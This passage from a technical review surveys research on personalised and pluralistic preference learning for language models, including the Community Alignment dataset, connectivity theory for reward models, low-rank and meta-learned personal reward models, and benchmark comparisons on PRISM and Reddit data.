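3. It writes the second with the first already in its context, so that the instruction steers it towards something different. The third and fourth follow in the same way.
4. Software splits the text at the marks, and a person chooses among the four answers.

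GPT-4o gave four ordinary answers to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and all of them began "Of course!" With the new instruction, its four answers were to offer a break, suggest talking through the task, propose five minutes of work, and defend slowing down for its own sake. The instruction doesn't mention any particular values, yet the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

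The researchers then tested whether this variety helps training. They paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three kinds of answers: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama. In place of people, a GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best fitted a target value. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices by several methods, and the same judge compared the trained models with the originals on held-out prompts. The table shows how often the smaller model beat its original after direct preference optimisation, with 50 per cent meaning no improvement.

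| Target value | Ordinary Llama answers | Original PRISM answers | Negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

When four answers express the same values, the judge declares a tie, the software picks a winner arbitrarily, and the model learns nothing about the target value from the label. Drawing answers from 21 models hardly helped, because the models have the same defaults.

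Zhang and colleagues say the gains hold across all methods and values, but their results contain an exception. When they gave the smaller model examples in its prompt instead of retraining it, negatively correlated answers produced a 43 per cent win rate for survival values, below the 49 per cent from PRISM's original answers. Plain fine-tuning towards secular-rational values also reached only 55 to 57 per cent. Still, the prompts and the judge's preferences were the same in all three conditions, so the experiment is good evidence that similar answers can hide a consistent preference.

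### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset in two rounds in 2025. In total, 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, 66 per cent of them in languages other than English. On the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer, and on later turns among four negatively correlated ones. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on identical answers. Annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing.

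The dataset still has large gaps. All annotators needed some English, even those who worked in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions and written explanations were in English. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call; they made up 12 per cent of the American annotators and 4 per cent of the Indian ones. In India, 69 per cent of annotators were men and about 82 per cent had at least a post-secondary degree. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education.

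The choice of topics may matter more. To produce the preset prompts, the researchers told Llama to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects, where people's values probably differ most. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but no one else judged the resulting answers. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, also wrote all the answers, so the data lack any view it cannot express well.

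Early attempts to use the dataset have had mixed results. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward model to data from 200 of the dataset's annotators with English-language data, with one part shared by everyone and another part for each person. The shared part predicted new choices about three percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model, but the personal parts added nothing measurable. The same method recovered individual differences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so it can detect them when they are strong enough, but it could have missed preferences that were weaker or of a kind it does not capture. People may also have chosen mostly on qualities they agree about, such as clarity, even when the answers differed in values.

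In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment and compared its answers with national profiles from a survey of managers. Training brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's. That fits Community Alignment's original survey, in which people disagreed over everyday prompts much more within countries than between them. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Community Alignment and PRISM mainly capture preferences about generic assistant answers rather than the cultural values behind them.

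The preferences a dataset appears to contain can depend heavily on how researchers built it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether people favour answers that agree with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. But in 70 per cent of Community Alignment's pairs the two answers were equally agreeable, compared with 40 per cent in HH-RLHF, so people had fewer chances to show a preference for agreement. The datasets also differed in their annotators, prompts and instructions, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the answers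 shown.

### What comparisons can recover

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training fits scores so that the predicted choices come as close as possible to people's real ones. It weights each pair of answers by how often the pair appears in the data, so a pair that never appears has no weight. When no set of scores fits all the choices, as in the Borda example, a different mix of pairs can produce different scores from the same people.

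In this theory, accuracy depends on two properties besides the amount of data and the flexibility of the reward model. One is the *margin*, the difference between two answers' true scores. A reward model that underestimates the margin by 1 point still ranks the answers correctly if the true margin is 2 points, but reverses their order if it is 0.2.

*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons pin down the differences that matter in the test. To calculate it, one takes two possible reward models, f and g, and asks how much they disagree on the training comparisons relative to how much they disagree on the test answers:

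ratio = (average squared difference between their margins on training comparisons) / (variance of f − g across test answers to the same prompt)

Connectivity, written λ, is the smallest ratio over all pairs of possible reward models. A value near zero means two models can look almost identical in training but behave very differently afterwards.

In the example of the grieving user, suppose f and g give every secular reply the same score, but f adds 2 points to religious replies and g subtracts 2. Their scores differ by 4 on religious replies and by 0 on secular ones. If half the test answers are religious, the variance of that difference is 4. If every training comparison is between two secular replies, f and g predict the same margins, so the ratio is 0 / 4 and connectivity is zero. If one training comparison in ten instead pairs a religious reply with a secular one, the average squared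 difference between their predicted margins is 1.6 (0.1 × 4²) and the ratio rises to 0.4. Connectivity could be lower than this, since another pair of reward models may be harder to tell apart.

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two properties in a guarantee. For any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k² × λ)

where D is a constant and C grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, typically in proportion to the square root of their number. Halving the connectivity then takes about four times as many comparisons to make up for it. When λ is zero, the formula guarantees nothing, however many comparisons the developer buys. The guarantee also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct and that the true scoring function is among those the reward model can learn.

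In tests on artificial data, connectivity was low both when the rejected answers were nearly always poor and when they were nearly always good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This suggests that answer sets work better when they include intermediate answers as well as stark contrasts.

The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

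| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit posts) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general requests) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better accuracy than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, as expected if connectivity matters. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity. But HH-RLHF had a larger margin than PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly four times its connectivity, yet gave no better accuracy. Four datasets are also too few to show that connectivity explains more than the fact that training works better on material similar to the test. The experiment did not compare groups of people, so only the theory links its results to differences in values.

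Developers cannot yet use the theory to calculate how many contrasting answers they need, because the true margins depend on the scores they are trying to learn. Pukdee and colleagues also leave open how to raise connectivity in practice.

### Real views or stereotypes?

Two dimensions describe anyone's values only coarsely. This barely weakens the negative finding, because a model that can't learn even these broad differences from the data is unlikely to learn finer ones. But it does weaken the case for the remedy, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because answers that vary more along two dimensions may not also vary in, say, the attitudes they express towards animals or risk.

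Using GPT-4o as a judge raises a different doubt. On the answers shown to participants, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 84 per cent of the time for traditional against secular-rational values, and 88 to 91 per cent for the other dimension. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores towards the middle, so they cannot explain why nearly all the models lean the same way, but GPT-4o could produce that pattern if it systematically labelled neutral replies as secular. In the training experiments, the models learned what GPT-4o regards as traditional, and no people with traditional values judged the results.

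The most serious objection is that a model asked for diverse answers may produce stereotypes. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model output, distinguishes erasure, in which a group hardly appears, from stereotyping, in which it appears only in simplified form. Negatively correlated sampling reduces erasure but could increase stereotyping.

Studies suggest that models playing survey respondents often reduce people to a single trait. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested eight models on combinations of identities, such as race with religion. In 75 to 82 per cent of the groups defined by two features,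 one feature alone explained the simulated answers better than the two added together. The models also tended to ignore race and religion, the strongest influences on real opinion. Writing four varied replies to a grieving user is a different task from impersonating a survey respondent, but a model that reduces people to one trait may well write a crude version of a religious reply.

Annotators can reject an answer that sounds inauthentic, which offers some protection. But if the only religious reply on offer is clumsy, believers may choose a secular one, and their choice will look like a preference for secular replies. Such misleading data would be worse than no data on the question. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that varied output may include views that few people in the relevant population hold.

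Developers can reduce this risk by using answers written by people. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its answer sets from Reddit comments, using software that selects comments relevant to the request but unlike those already chosen, and mixes popular comments with unpopular ones. These answers express views people chose to post, although Reddit's users are an unrepresentative group. In a pilot before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues let about 200 people in each country describe the reply they wanted if none of the answers suited them. Adding that option to ordinary data collection would show developers which views their answer sets leave out, though someone would have to read and sort the descriptions.

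## Learning a new person's values from a few comparisons

Once people have compared answers that really differ, a developer can try to learn what each person wants. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of comparisons, while the average PRISM participant rated about 45 answers. A *low-rank reward model* needs far fewer comparisons from each person because it represents everyone's preferences as weighted combinations of the same few components. The developer learns the components from everyone's comparisons, then uses a new person's comparisons only to estimate that person's weights.

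### Shared scoring functions and personal weights

A pooled reward model gives each answer one score. A low-rank reward model gives it several, one from each of K shared scoring functions, written φ₁ to φ_K. Each person has K *user weights*, which say how much each function counts for that person. User u's overall score for answer A is

r_u(A) = w_u1 × φ₁(A) + … + w_uK × φ_K(A)

The Bradley-Terry formula then works as before, except that the prediction now depends on who is choosing:

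P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_u · d)), where d = φ(A) − φ(B)

Here d is the *feature difference*, a list of how far A outscores B on each function. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching entry in d and adding the results.

The term "low-rank" comes from algebra. People's scores for answers can be arranged in a table with a row for every person and a column for every possible answer. If all the scores are mixtures of the same K functions, the table is the product of two much smaller ones, which hold people's weights and the answers' scores on each function. Recommender systems have long used this structure to predict which films a viewer will like from a few ratings. But nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes an answer's score on each function from its text. The simplest version replaces an existing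 reward model's final layer, which outputs one number, with a layer that outputs K numbers.

Training starts with rough guesses for the functions and the weights, then adjusts both to reduce the same penalty as for a pooled reward model. Bose and colleagues average the penalty within each person before summing across people, so someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten, unlike in the usual pooled fit.

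This joint fit is harder than a pooled one because the best functions and the best weights depend on each other. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely with the starting guesses. They got more stable results by starting from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two small ones, and by penalising large weights. Even then, the data do not determine a unique set of functions. Predictions stay the same if one function's scores are doubled and everybody's weight on it is halved, or if two functions are blended and the weights adjusted to match. The learned functions therefore need not correspond to nameable qualities such as warmth or brevity.

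For a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights. This is much easier because it is ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns, so the search cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. It also takes so little compute that the developer can repeat it as the person makes more choices or their values change.

Suppose two functions happen to measure warmth and brevity, and a newcomer's current weights on them are (0.5, 1.5). Answer A scores one point higher on warmth and answer B one point higher on brevity, so the feature difference is (1, −1). The weighted difference is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1) = −1, so the model predicts that the newcomer will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27 per cent.

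The newcomer picks A anyway. To update the weights, the program multiplies the feature difference by the size of the surprise, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, and by a step size that the developer sets. With a step size of 0.5,

new weights = (0.5, 1.5) + 0.5 × 0.73 × (1, −1) ≈ (0.87, 1.13)

The predicted chance of choosing A in the same comparison rises from 27 to 43 per cent. With a step size of 1, it would have risen to 61 per cent. The model learns faster with larger steps, but one careless click can then reverse a prediction.

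The update also changes predictions about prompts the newcomer has never seen. If one reply to another prompt is three points warmer and one point less brief than its rival, the predicted chance that the newcomer will prefer it rises from 50 to 81 per cent. This lets a low-rank model learn a lot from a few comparisons, but it also means that a wrong update affects predictions just as widely as a correct one.

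### Other ways to represent a person

Bose and colleagues require a person's weights to be zero or more and add up to one. For example, the weights (0.5, 1.5) would have to become (0.25, 0.75), with any difference in overall strength moved into the scoring functions. This leaves fewer possibilities to search, but it rules out a negative weight on warmth, so the model needs another function that rewards coolness to represent someone who dislikes warm replies. Shenfeld and colleagues allow any weights, including negative ones.

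*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each person by an ideal point on a map where similar answers lie close together. In this model, people prefer the answers nearest their ideal point. The program computes that point as a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, and fits only the weights for a new person. Unlike a weight on brevity, which can only favour shorter or longer replies, an ideal point can represent a preference for medium length. In a second version, each person has a preferred direction that depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is mathematically a low-rank reward model.

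For a simplified linear version of PAL, Chen and colleagues proved how far predictions for unseen users can fall short of the best the model could do. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

√((D² + D × K²) / N) + √(K / m)

where D is the length of the list of numbers that represents an answer, K the number of prototypes, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons from each person, newcomers included. Four times as many comparisons from a newcomer halve the second term. But they do nothing about the first, which shrinks only when the developer recruits more training users. The proof also assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the training users.

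In one experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 91.6 per cent of unseen users' choices after ten comparisons from each user, while a rival personalised method predicted 55 per cent. But the preferences in this test were artificial, with a majority wanting the longer summary and a minority wanting the shorter one. A few choices are enough to tell which group a user belongs to, so the result shows that PAL works when people differ in a simple and consistent way, which real people rarely do.

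*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces *variational preference learning*, or VPL, which replaces user weights with a neural network called an encoder. The encoder turns a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, the latent user code, which the reward model takes as an extra input when it scores an answer. Adding a new person therefore takes one pass through the encoder and no fitting, and the code can affect scores in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. During training, the program adds random noise to the codes so that the reward model learns to give sensible scores for codes that were not in the training data.

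*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports two practical weaknesses in VPL. The encoder accepts only a fixed number of comparisons, so a version built for 20 cannot use a newcomer's first five. Training can also end in "posterior collapse", where the reward model does not use the code and gives everyone the same scores.

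Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, developed, returns to weighted sums but pays attention to where a newcomer's weights start. After only a few comparisons, the weights are still close to their starting values, so a poor start does lasting damage. MRM's training rehearses the arrival of a newcomer:

1. The program takes a training user and gives that person the shared starting weights.
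2. It adapts the weights with a tenth of the person's comparisons.
3. It tests the adapted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. It changes the starting weights and the scoring functions so that step 2 would have led to better results in step 3.

The program repeats this for all training users and gives more influence to those it predicts badly. This produces starting weights that tend to work well after a small adjustment, and they may differ from the average person's weights.

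All these methods require a record of which comparisons came from the same person, at least during training, but Kalra and colleagues' method, P3L, does not. For every comparison, it subtracts the numerical representation of the rejected option from that of the chosen one, then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these differences vary most. It keeps each direction together with its opposite, since some people may want more of what others want less of. A newcomer then answers some questions, and P3L weights each direction by how well it predicts the answers.

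This can work without the annotators' identities because the directions mostly describe how the options differ. If the annotators had made the opposite choices, the differences would have changed sign, but the directions would have stayed the same. Information about a newcomer's values comes mainly from their own replies. However, P3L can miss a quality people care about if the recorded options hardly vary in it.

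Kalra and colleagues tested P3L with artificial users who each wanted one thing, on simulated control tasks such as driving, reaching with a robot arm and working in a kitchen. In the hardest kitchen test, robots could do four tasks. The researchers compared P3L with a version that used identities to learn its representations.

| Method | User identities in training | Choices predicted correctly | Robots that did the task the user wanted |
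|---|---|---|---|
| P3L | No | 72% | 5% |
| P3L with identities | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| VPL | Yes | 52% | 10% |

Removing the annotators' identities lowered the prediction score by six percentage points and the behaviour score by 61. Reinforcement learning can exploit reward-model errors that rarely affect a test of ordinary comparisons. The result supports the advice to keep annotator codes where privacy allows. It also means that a system trained with a reward model that predicts a person's choices well may still not do what that person wants. Most studies of personalised reward models measure only how well they predict choices.

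### Choosing the next question

In the example with warmth and brevity, the newcomer's choice changed both weights but left their sum at 2. A comparison between warmth and brevity shows which matters more to the newcomer, but not whether either matters much, so asking ten more questions of the same kind would waste the newcomer's time.

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose each question according to the answers so far, a technique called active learning. They look for the pair of answers about which the prediction could be most wrong, given all the weights that are still plausible for this person. For a pair with feature difference d, this uncertainty is proportional to

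√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + the sum of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ over past questions

H is a table of how much has been learned from past questions in each direction, and p is the predicted probability for each question. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where a choice is most informative. The term βI comes from the penalty on large weights and keeps the uncertainty finite before the first question.

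With β = 1, the uncertainty about a newcomer's first pair is 1.41, whether one answer is warmer and the other briefer, a feature difference of (1, −1), or one answer is both, (1, 1). After five questions of the first kind with roughly even odds, the uncertainty about another such pair drops to 0.76. It is still 1.41 for a pair in which one answer is both warmer and briefer, so that is the pair to show next. If the newcomer doesn't reliably choose that answer, neither quality matters much to them.

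The researchers work out which feature difference would be most informative, then steer a language model to generate two answers that differ in that way, instead of waiting for a suitable pair to turn up. This helps them learn one person's values, much as Community Alignment's varied answers helped with learning a population's.

With this procedure, Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 questions to estimate a person's weights. In a test with people, participants preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. That is a substantial margin for a few minutes of work, but the test measured the whole system, not how much the choice of questions contributed. Some of the margin may also come from qualities that most people like, rather than from tailoring answers to the individual. Comparing each person's answers with answers tailored to somebody else would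 separate these two effects.

### When a newcomer values something new

Fitting only the weights assumes that the shared functions already cover whatever the newcomer cares about. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies what the training users must be like for a system to learn such functions. In Kang's model, a system serves a fixed group of users for many rounds. In each round, one user asks something and picks among several answers, and the system refits all the weights and functions. Kang measures *regret*, the value a user loses when the system's top-ranked answer is not the best one for them.

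The theorem depends on users being diverse enough that their weights together span all the reward directions that can change somebody's best answer. With this diversity, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, so the system eventually stops making mistakes. Without it, every learning procedure in a broad class has cases in which regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

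A calculation shows what "span" means here. Let g be the list of errors that the learned scoring functions make on some answer. User u's score for that answer is then wrong by w_u · g. The system can detect the error only if it affects people's choices, which requires the average of (w_u · g)² over all users to be above zero.

Suppose two users have weights (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the second function has an error of 1, so that g = (0, 1). The error affects neither user's score, so the average error is 0. Even a much larger error in that function wouldn't change their choices. Adding a thousand people with weights like (1, 0) leaves the average at 0, but adding one person with weights (0, 1) to the original two raises it to 1/3 and reveals the error. Detecting an error in a function therefore requires someone who cares about what that function measures, however many other people are included.

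The condition doesn't require every conceivable kind of person, since only directions that can change a best answer count. But the theorem's other assumptions are demanding. For every user and prompt, the best answer must beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, which rules out the near-ties that are common in real conversations. The true scoring functions must also be among those the system can learn. The fixed limit on regret may also be large. Kang's main simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, which is far more data than ten comparisons from a newcomer. The theorem can help developers decide whom to recruit, but not how many questions to ask.

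Kang's theorem concerns a fixed group of users, but the same reasoning shows what happens to a newcomer. Suppose the scoring functions have to cover warmth, brevity and whether a reply draws on religious faith, but none of the training users gives weight to faith. The developer then can't learn the third function from the data and ends up with only warmth and brevity.

A new person has true weights of 0.5 for warmth, 0.5 for length and 2 for religious content. Offered a religious and a secular reply of equal warmth and length, this person picks the religious one 88 per cent of the time. The model has features only for warmth and length, so the feature difference is (0, 0) and it predicts 50 per cent whatever its fitted weights, even after a hundred more comparisons.

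The outcome is worse if the religious replies are also warmer. The fitting program then fits the newcomer's choices as a preference for warmth, and the system starts to produce effusive secular replies. Its predictions may look good until someone tests it on a choice between a warm secular reply and a plain religious one. A developer can catch some of these cases by repeating a few questions to check whether the person's choices are consistent. If they are, but the model keeps predicting them badly, the cause is more likely a missing scoring function than carelessness.

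Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL also cannot represent a newcomer who is more extreme than every prototype, even along a dimension on which the prototypes differ, because a weighted average of prototypes always lies between them. If the prototypes correspond to weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on brevity, PAL can assign a weight of at most 0.8 to someone whose true weight is 0.95. They suggest adding or updating prototypes as new people arrive, but leave this to future work.

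One remedy is to take the directions from the answers rather than from the training users' values. Kalra and colleagues trained P3L on some of their artificial users and tested it on a newcomer who wanted something none of the others had wanted. After 30 questions, the version without identities predicted 94 per cent of the newcomer's choices in the robot-arm task and 78 per cent in the driving task. VPL predicted 42 and 43 per cent, which is worse than chance. Since P3L's directions describe how behaviours differ, they can include one that no training user valued. But text can differ in far more ways than a robot arm's movements, so a language model would probably need many more directions, and each added direction means more questions for the newcomer.

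### Results on real preferences

These methods look strong when researchers have built clear differences into the data, but the gains have been small on real people's choices. Cai and colleagues ran the most useful comparison because they tested the main methods on the same two datasets.

From PRISM, Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 participants with at least six conversations each. Half were training users and half were unseen users. For each unseen user, they fitted the person's weights on half of the conversations and tested on the rest. The second dataset was Reddit summaries with the annotators' real choices, not the artificial preferences from the PAL experiment. It had only 40 annotators, but each had judged about 3,750 pairs. The researchers used 100 or 150 pairs from each training user and 50 from each unseen user. They repeated everything with 20 random splits.

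The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over unseen users. SynthesizeMe, the strongest earlier method on PRISM, writes a short description of the person from their past choices and gives it to a language model.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
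| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM, same base model as most rivals | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

On PRISM, the earlier personalised methods scored between 61.4 and 64.5 per cent, and most of them did no better than the pooled model. MRM scored 65.2 per cent, which is one more correct prediction in every hundred than the pooled model made. Part of that gain comes from a newer base model, since MRM scored 64.9 per cent with the older one that most of its rivals used.

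It is also unclear how much of MRM's advantage comes from personalisation. In the PRISM experiment, training used a single adaptation step with a learning rate of 0.001, so each person's weights may have stayed very close to the shared starting weights. In that case, some of the improvement would come from scoring functions that are better for everybody. But MRM's accuracy rose as newcomers supplied more examples, so adaptation does contribute something. Testing the same model with its starting weights left unchanged would show how much.

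More data per person helped low-rank methods in particular. LoRe was 1.1 points worse than the pooled model on PRISM but 0.8 and 0.6 points better on Reddit. MRM's lead over the pooled model grew from 1.0 to between 1.6 and 1.8 points. These gains are still small given that each newcomer supplied 50 comparisons, more than most users of a chat assistant would volunteer.

Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy for the people served worst. With the older base model, the complete MRM correctly predicted only 37.9 per cent of choices for the bottom tenth of unseen PRISM users. In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, accuracy was 36.1 per cent without the learned starting weights.

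Chance could account for much of the bottom tenth's result of below 50 per cent, because PRISM users have only about three test conversations each. If the model predicted everyone's choices with exactly 65 per cent accuracy and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37 per cent. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned the opposite of what these people want. Researchers would have to test the same people a second time to find out whether the model consistently predicts their choices badly.

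Other comparisons have produced similarly modest results. According to Kang's summary, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk et al., 2025) found that methods without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of the resulting systems' answers. This finding is more serious than the PRISM figures alone, since the purpose of personalisation is to produce better answers.

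*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Its 2,830 questions come from a collection that pairs each question with the asker's history and a rubric of what that person wants from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the rubric and another meant not to. Human raters scored how well the answers met the person's criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 and the second about 1.5. A reward model passes an item if it scores the first answer higher.

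The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, got 72 to 76 per cent right, depending on the subject area. It had no information about the person, so its score measures how far personal criteria overlap with what people generally like. The rejected answers were also rated slightly lower for general quality (4.3 to 4.7, against 4.9 to 5.0), which may have helped. Models that received the person's actual criteria were nearly perfect.

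Among small models trained for the purpose, the pooled version scored 58 to 61 per cent and VPL 58 to 67, while PAL scored 49 to 51, no better than chance. The benchmark is a weak test of learning from a few comparisons, though, because it has only one question per person. Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for several comparisons per user, so PAL's low scores may reflect a poor fit between the method and the test.

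Ma and colleagues also checked whether scores on their benchmark predict how well a reward model works in training. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of a small language model's answers after it was trained with each one. The rank correlation was 0.37 for their benchmark and 0.14 for one based on PRISM (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). With only six models these numbers are rough, but they are another reason not to read much into a difference of one percentage point.

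### Noise, weak data or weak methods?

If people's choices are partly random, no method can predict them all. In the earlier example, the newcomer has a 73 per cent chance of picking B, so even a model with the exact weights will be wrong 27 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 65 per cent on PRISM could be close to the highest accuracy possible or far below it. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same pairs twice.

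Indirect evidence suggests that personal preferences are hard to judge reliably. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took real conversations from existing datasets, had language models infer facts about the users and write personalised answers, and collected human judgments at every stage. In 54.6 per cent of cases, annotators found the personalised answer no better than a generic one. They often disagreed about whether an inferred fact was sound, with an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reward models trained on the ratings of answers tracked human ratings only modestly. But the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and people may know their own preferences much better than others can guess them.

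Models that received a person's criteria made almost no mistakes on Personalized RewardBench, so noise cannot explain the failures there. The models that failed either did not have this information or could not extract it from the person's history.

There is stronger evidence that the data are the limitation. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a public collection of choices between AI-generated images and found that it beat the previous best method even with a single prototype, which means no personalisation. They then added red or blue filters to the images and created one artificial group that preferred red tones and another that preferred blue. PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of these choices, against 75.4 per cent for a pooled model. The method could learn differences between people, but the original data seem to have contained few of them.

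Chen and colleagues blame the way researchers collect such data. Annotators who must follow a strict rubric apply the researchers' criteria instead of their own. This may also explain why 50 comparisons per newcomer helped so little on the Reddit dataset. It has plenty of comparisons, but they came from contractors whom OpenAI had trained to agree on the task. PRISM participants were free to follow their own taste and may disagree with each other, but each contributed too few conversations, and many of the answers they compared expressed similar values.

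The training method also affects how well a reward model adapts to new preferences. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that combine several scoring functions, called experts, with weights that depend on the prompt. They found that ordinary training produces experts that behave almost identically, so reweighting them achieves little. They added penalties that push the experts apart and make the model rely on only a few of them for each prompt. With 50 examples of a new set of preferences, accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the same architecture without the penalties. In another test, the penalties lowered accuracy on general preferences by two to three points.

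On PRISM, by contrast, better methods have so far made little difference. Learning the starting weights raised MRM's accuracy from 63.1 to 64.9 per cent, and using more than two scoring functions did not noticeably improve it. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a far more elaborate method, in which a language model writes a persona and a rubric for each user and also draws on the preferences of similar users. It improved on earlier methods by 2.3 per cent on average across personalised benchmarks.

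Weak data are therefore the most likely main reason for the small gains on PRISM. The same kinds of method that barely beat a pooled model there succeed when people differ strongly and the examples show those differences. Noise may still matter, since weak preferences and random choices are hard to tell apart in a handful of comparisons. Real people may also differ less than the artificial users on whom these methods do well.

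A single study could distinguish between the explanations. It would ask several hundred people to make at least 100 comparisons each, among answers written to express different values, and to judge some pairs twice without warning, which would show how predictable people are. If the methods' accuracy kept rising between the tenth comparison and the hundredth, scarce data would be the problem. If it levelled off well below the rate at which people agree with their own earlier choices, the problem would be the methods.

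## Using stated reasons and written principles instead of more comparisons

People usually have a reason for preferring one answer to another, but a comparison doesn't record it. Suppose two replies to a question about diets differ in four ways: the first is longer, is warmer, cites studies, and recommends seeing a doctor. A person picks the first. Even if only one of these differences mattered, the choice doesn't show which, and each would predict different choices on other prompts. A developer would need at least two more carefully chosen comparisons to find out. If the person writes "it cited studies", the developer knows the reason and can check any other answer for citations, including answers nobody has rated.

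However, people can be wrong about their own reasons, or give respectable-sounding reasons instead of their real ones. Length strongly affected returning PRISM participants' choices, yet few people would write that they liked an answer because it was longer. Developers therefore need to check stated reasons against the choices people make.

### Criteria from 1,000 people

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to value-laden prompts, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts. For each one, they ranked four answers and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a good answer avoids this) to 10 (a good answer does this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

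The OpenAI researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or too subjective to check. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they arranged into two kinds of rubric, or list of criteria for scoring an answer. The full rubric for a prompt keeps every usable criterion, about 15 on average, even if some contradict each other. The core rubric keeps at most four compatible criteria with high average ratings.

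An answer's core score is the share of the criteria it meets. For the full score, each criterion that the answer meets adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

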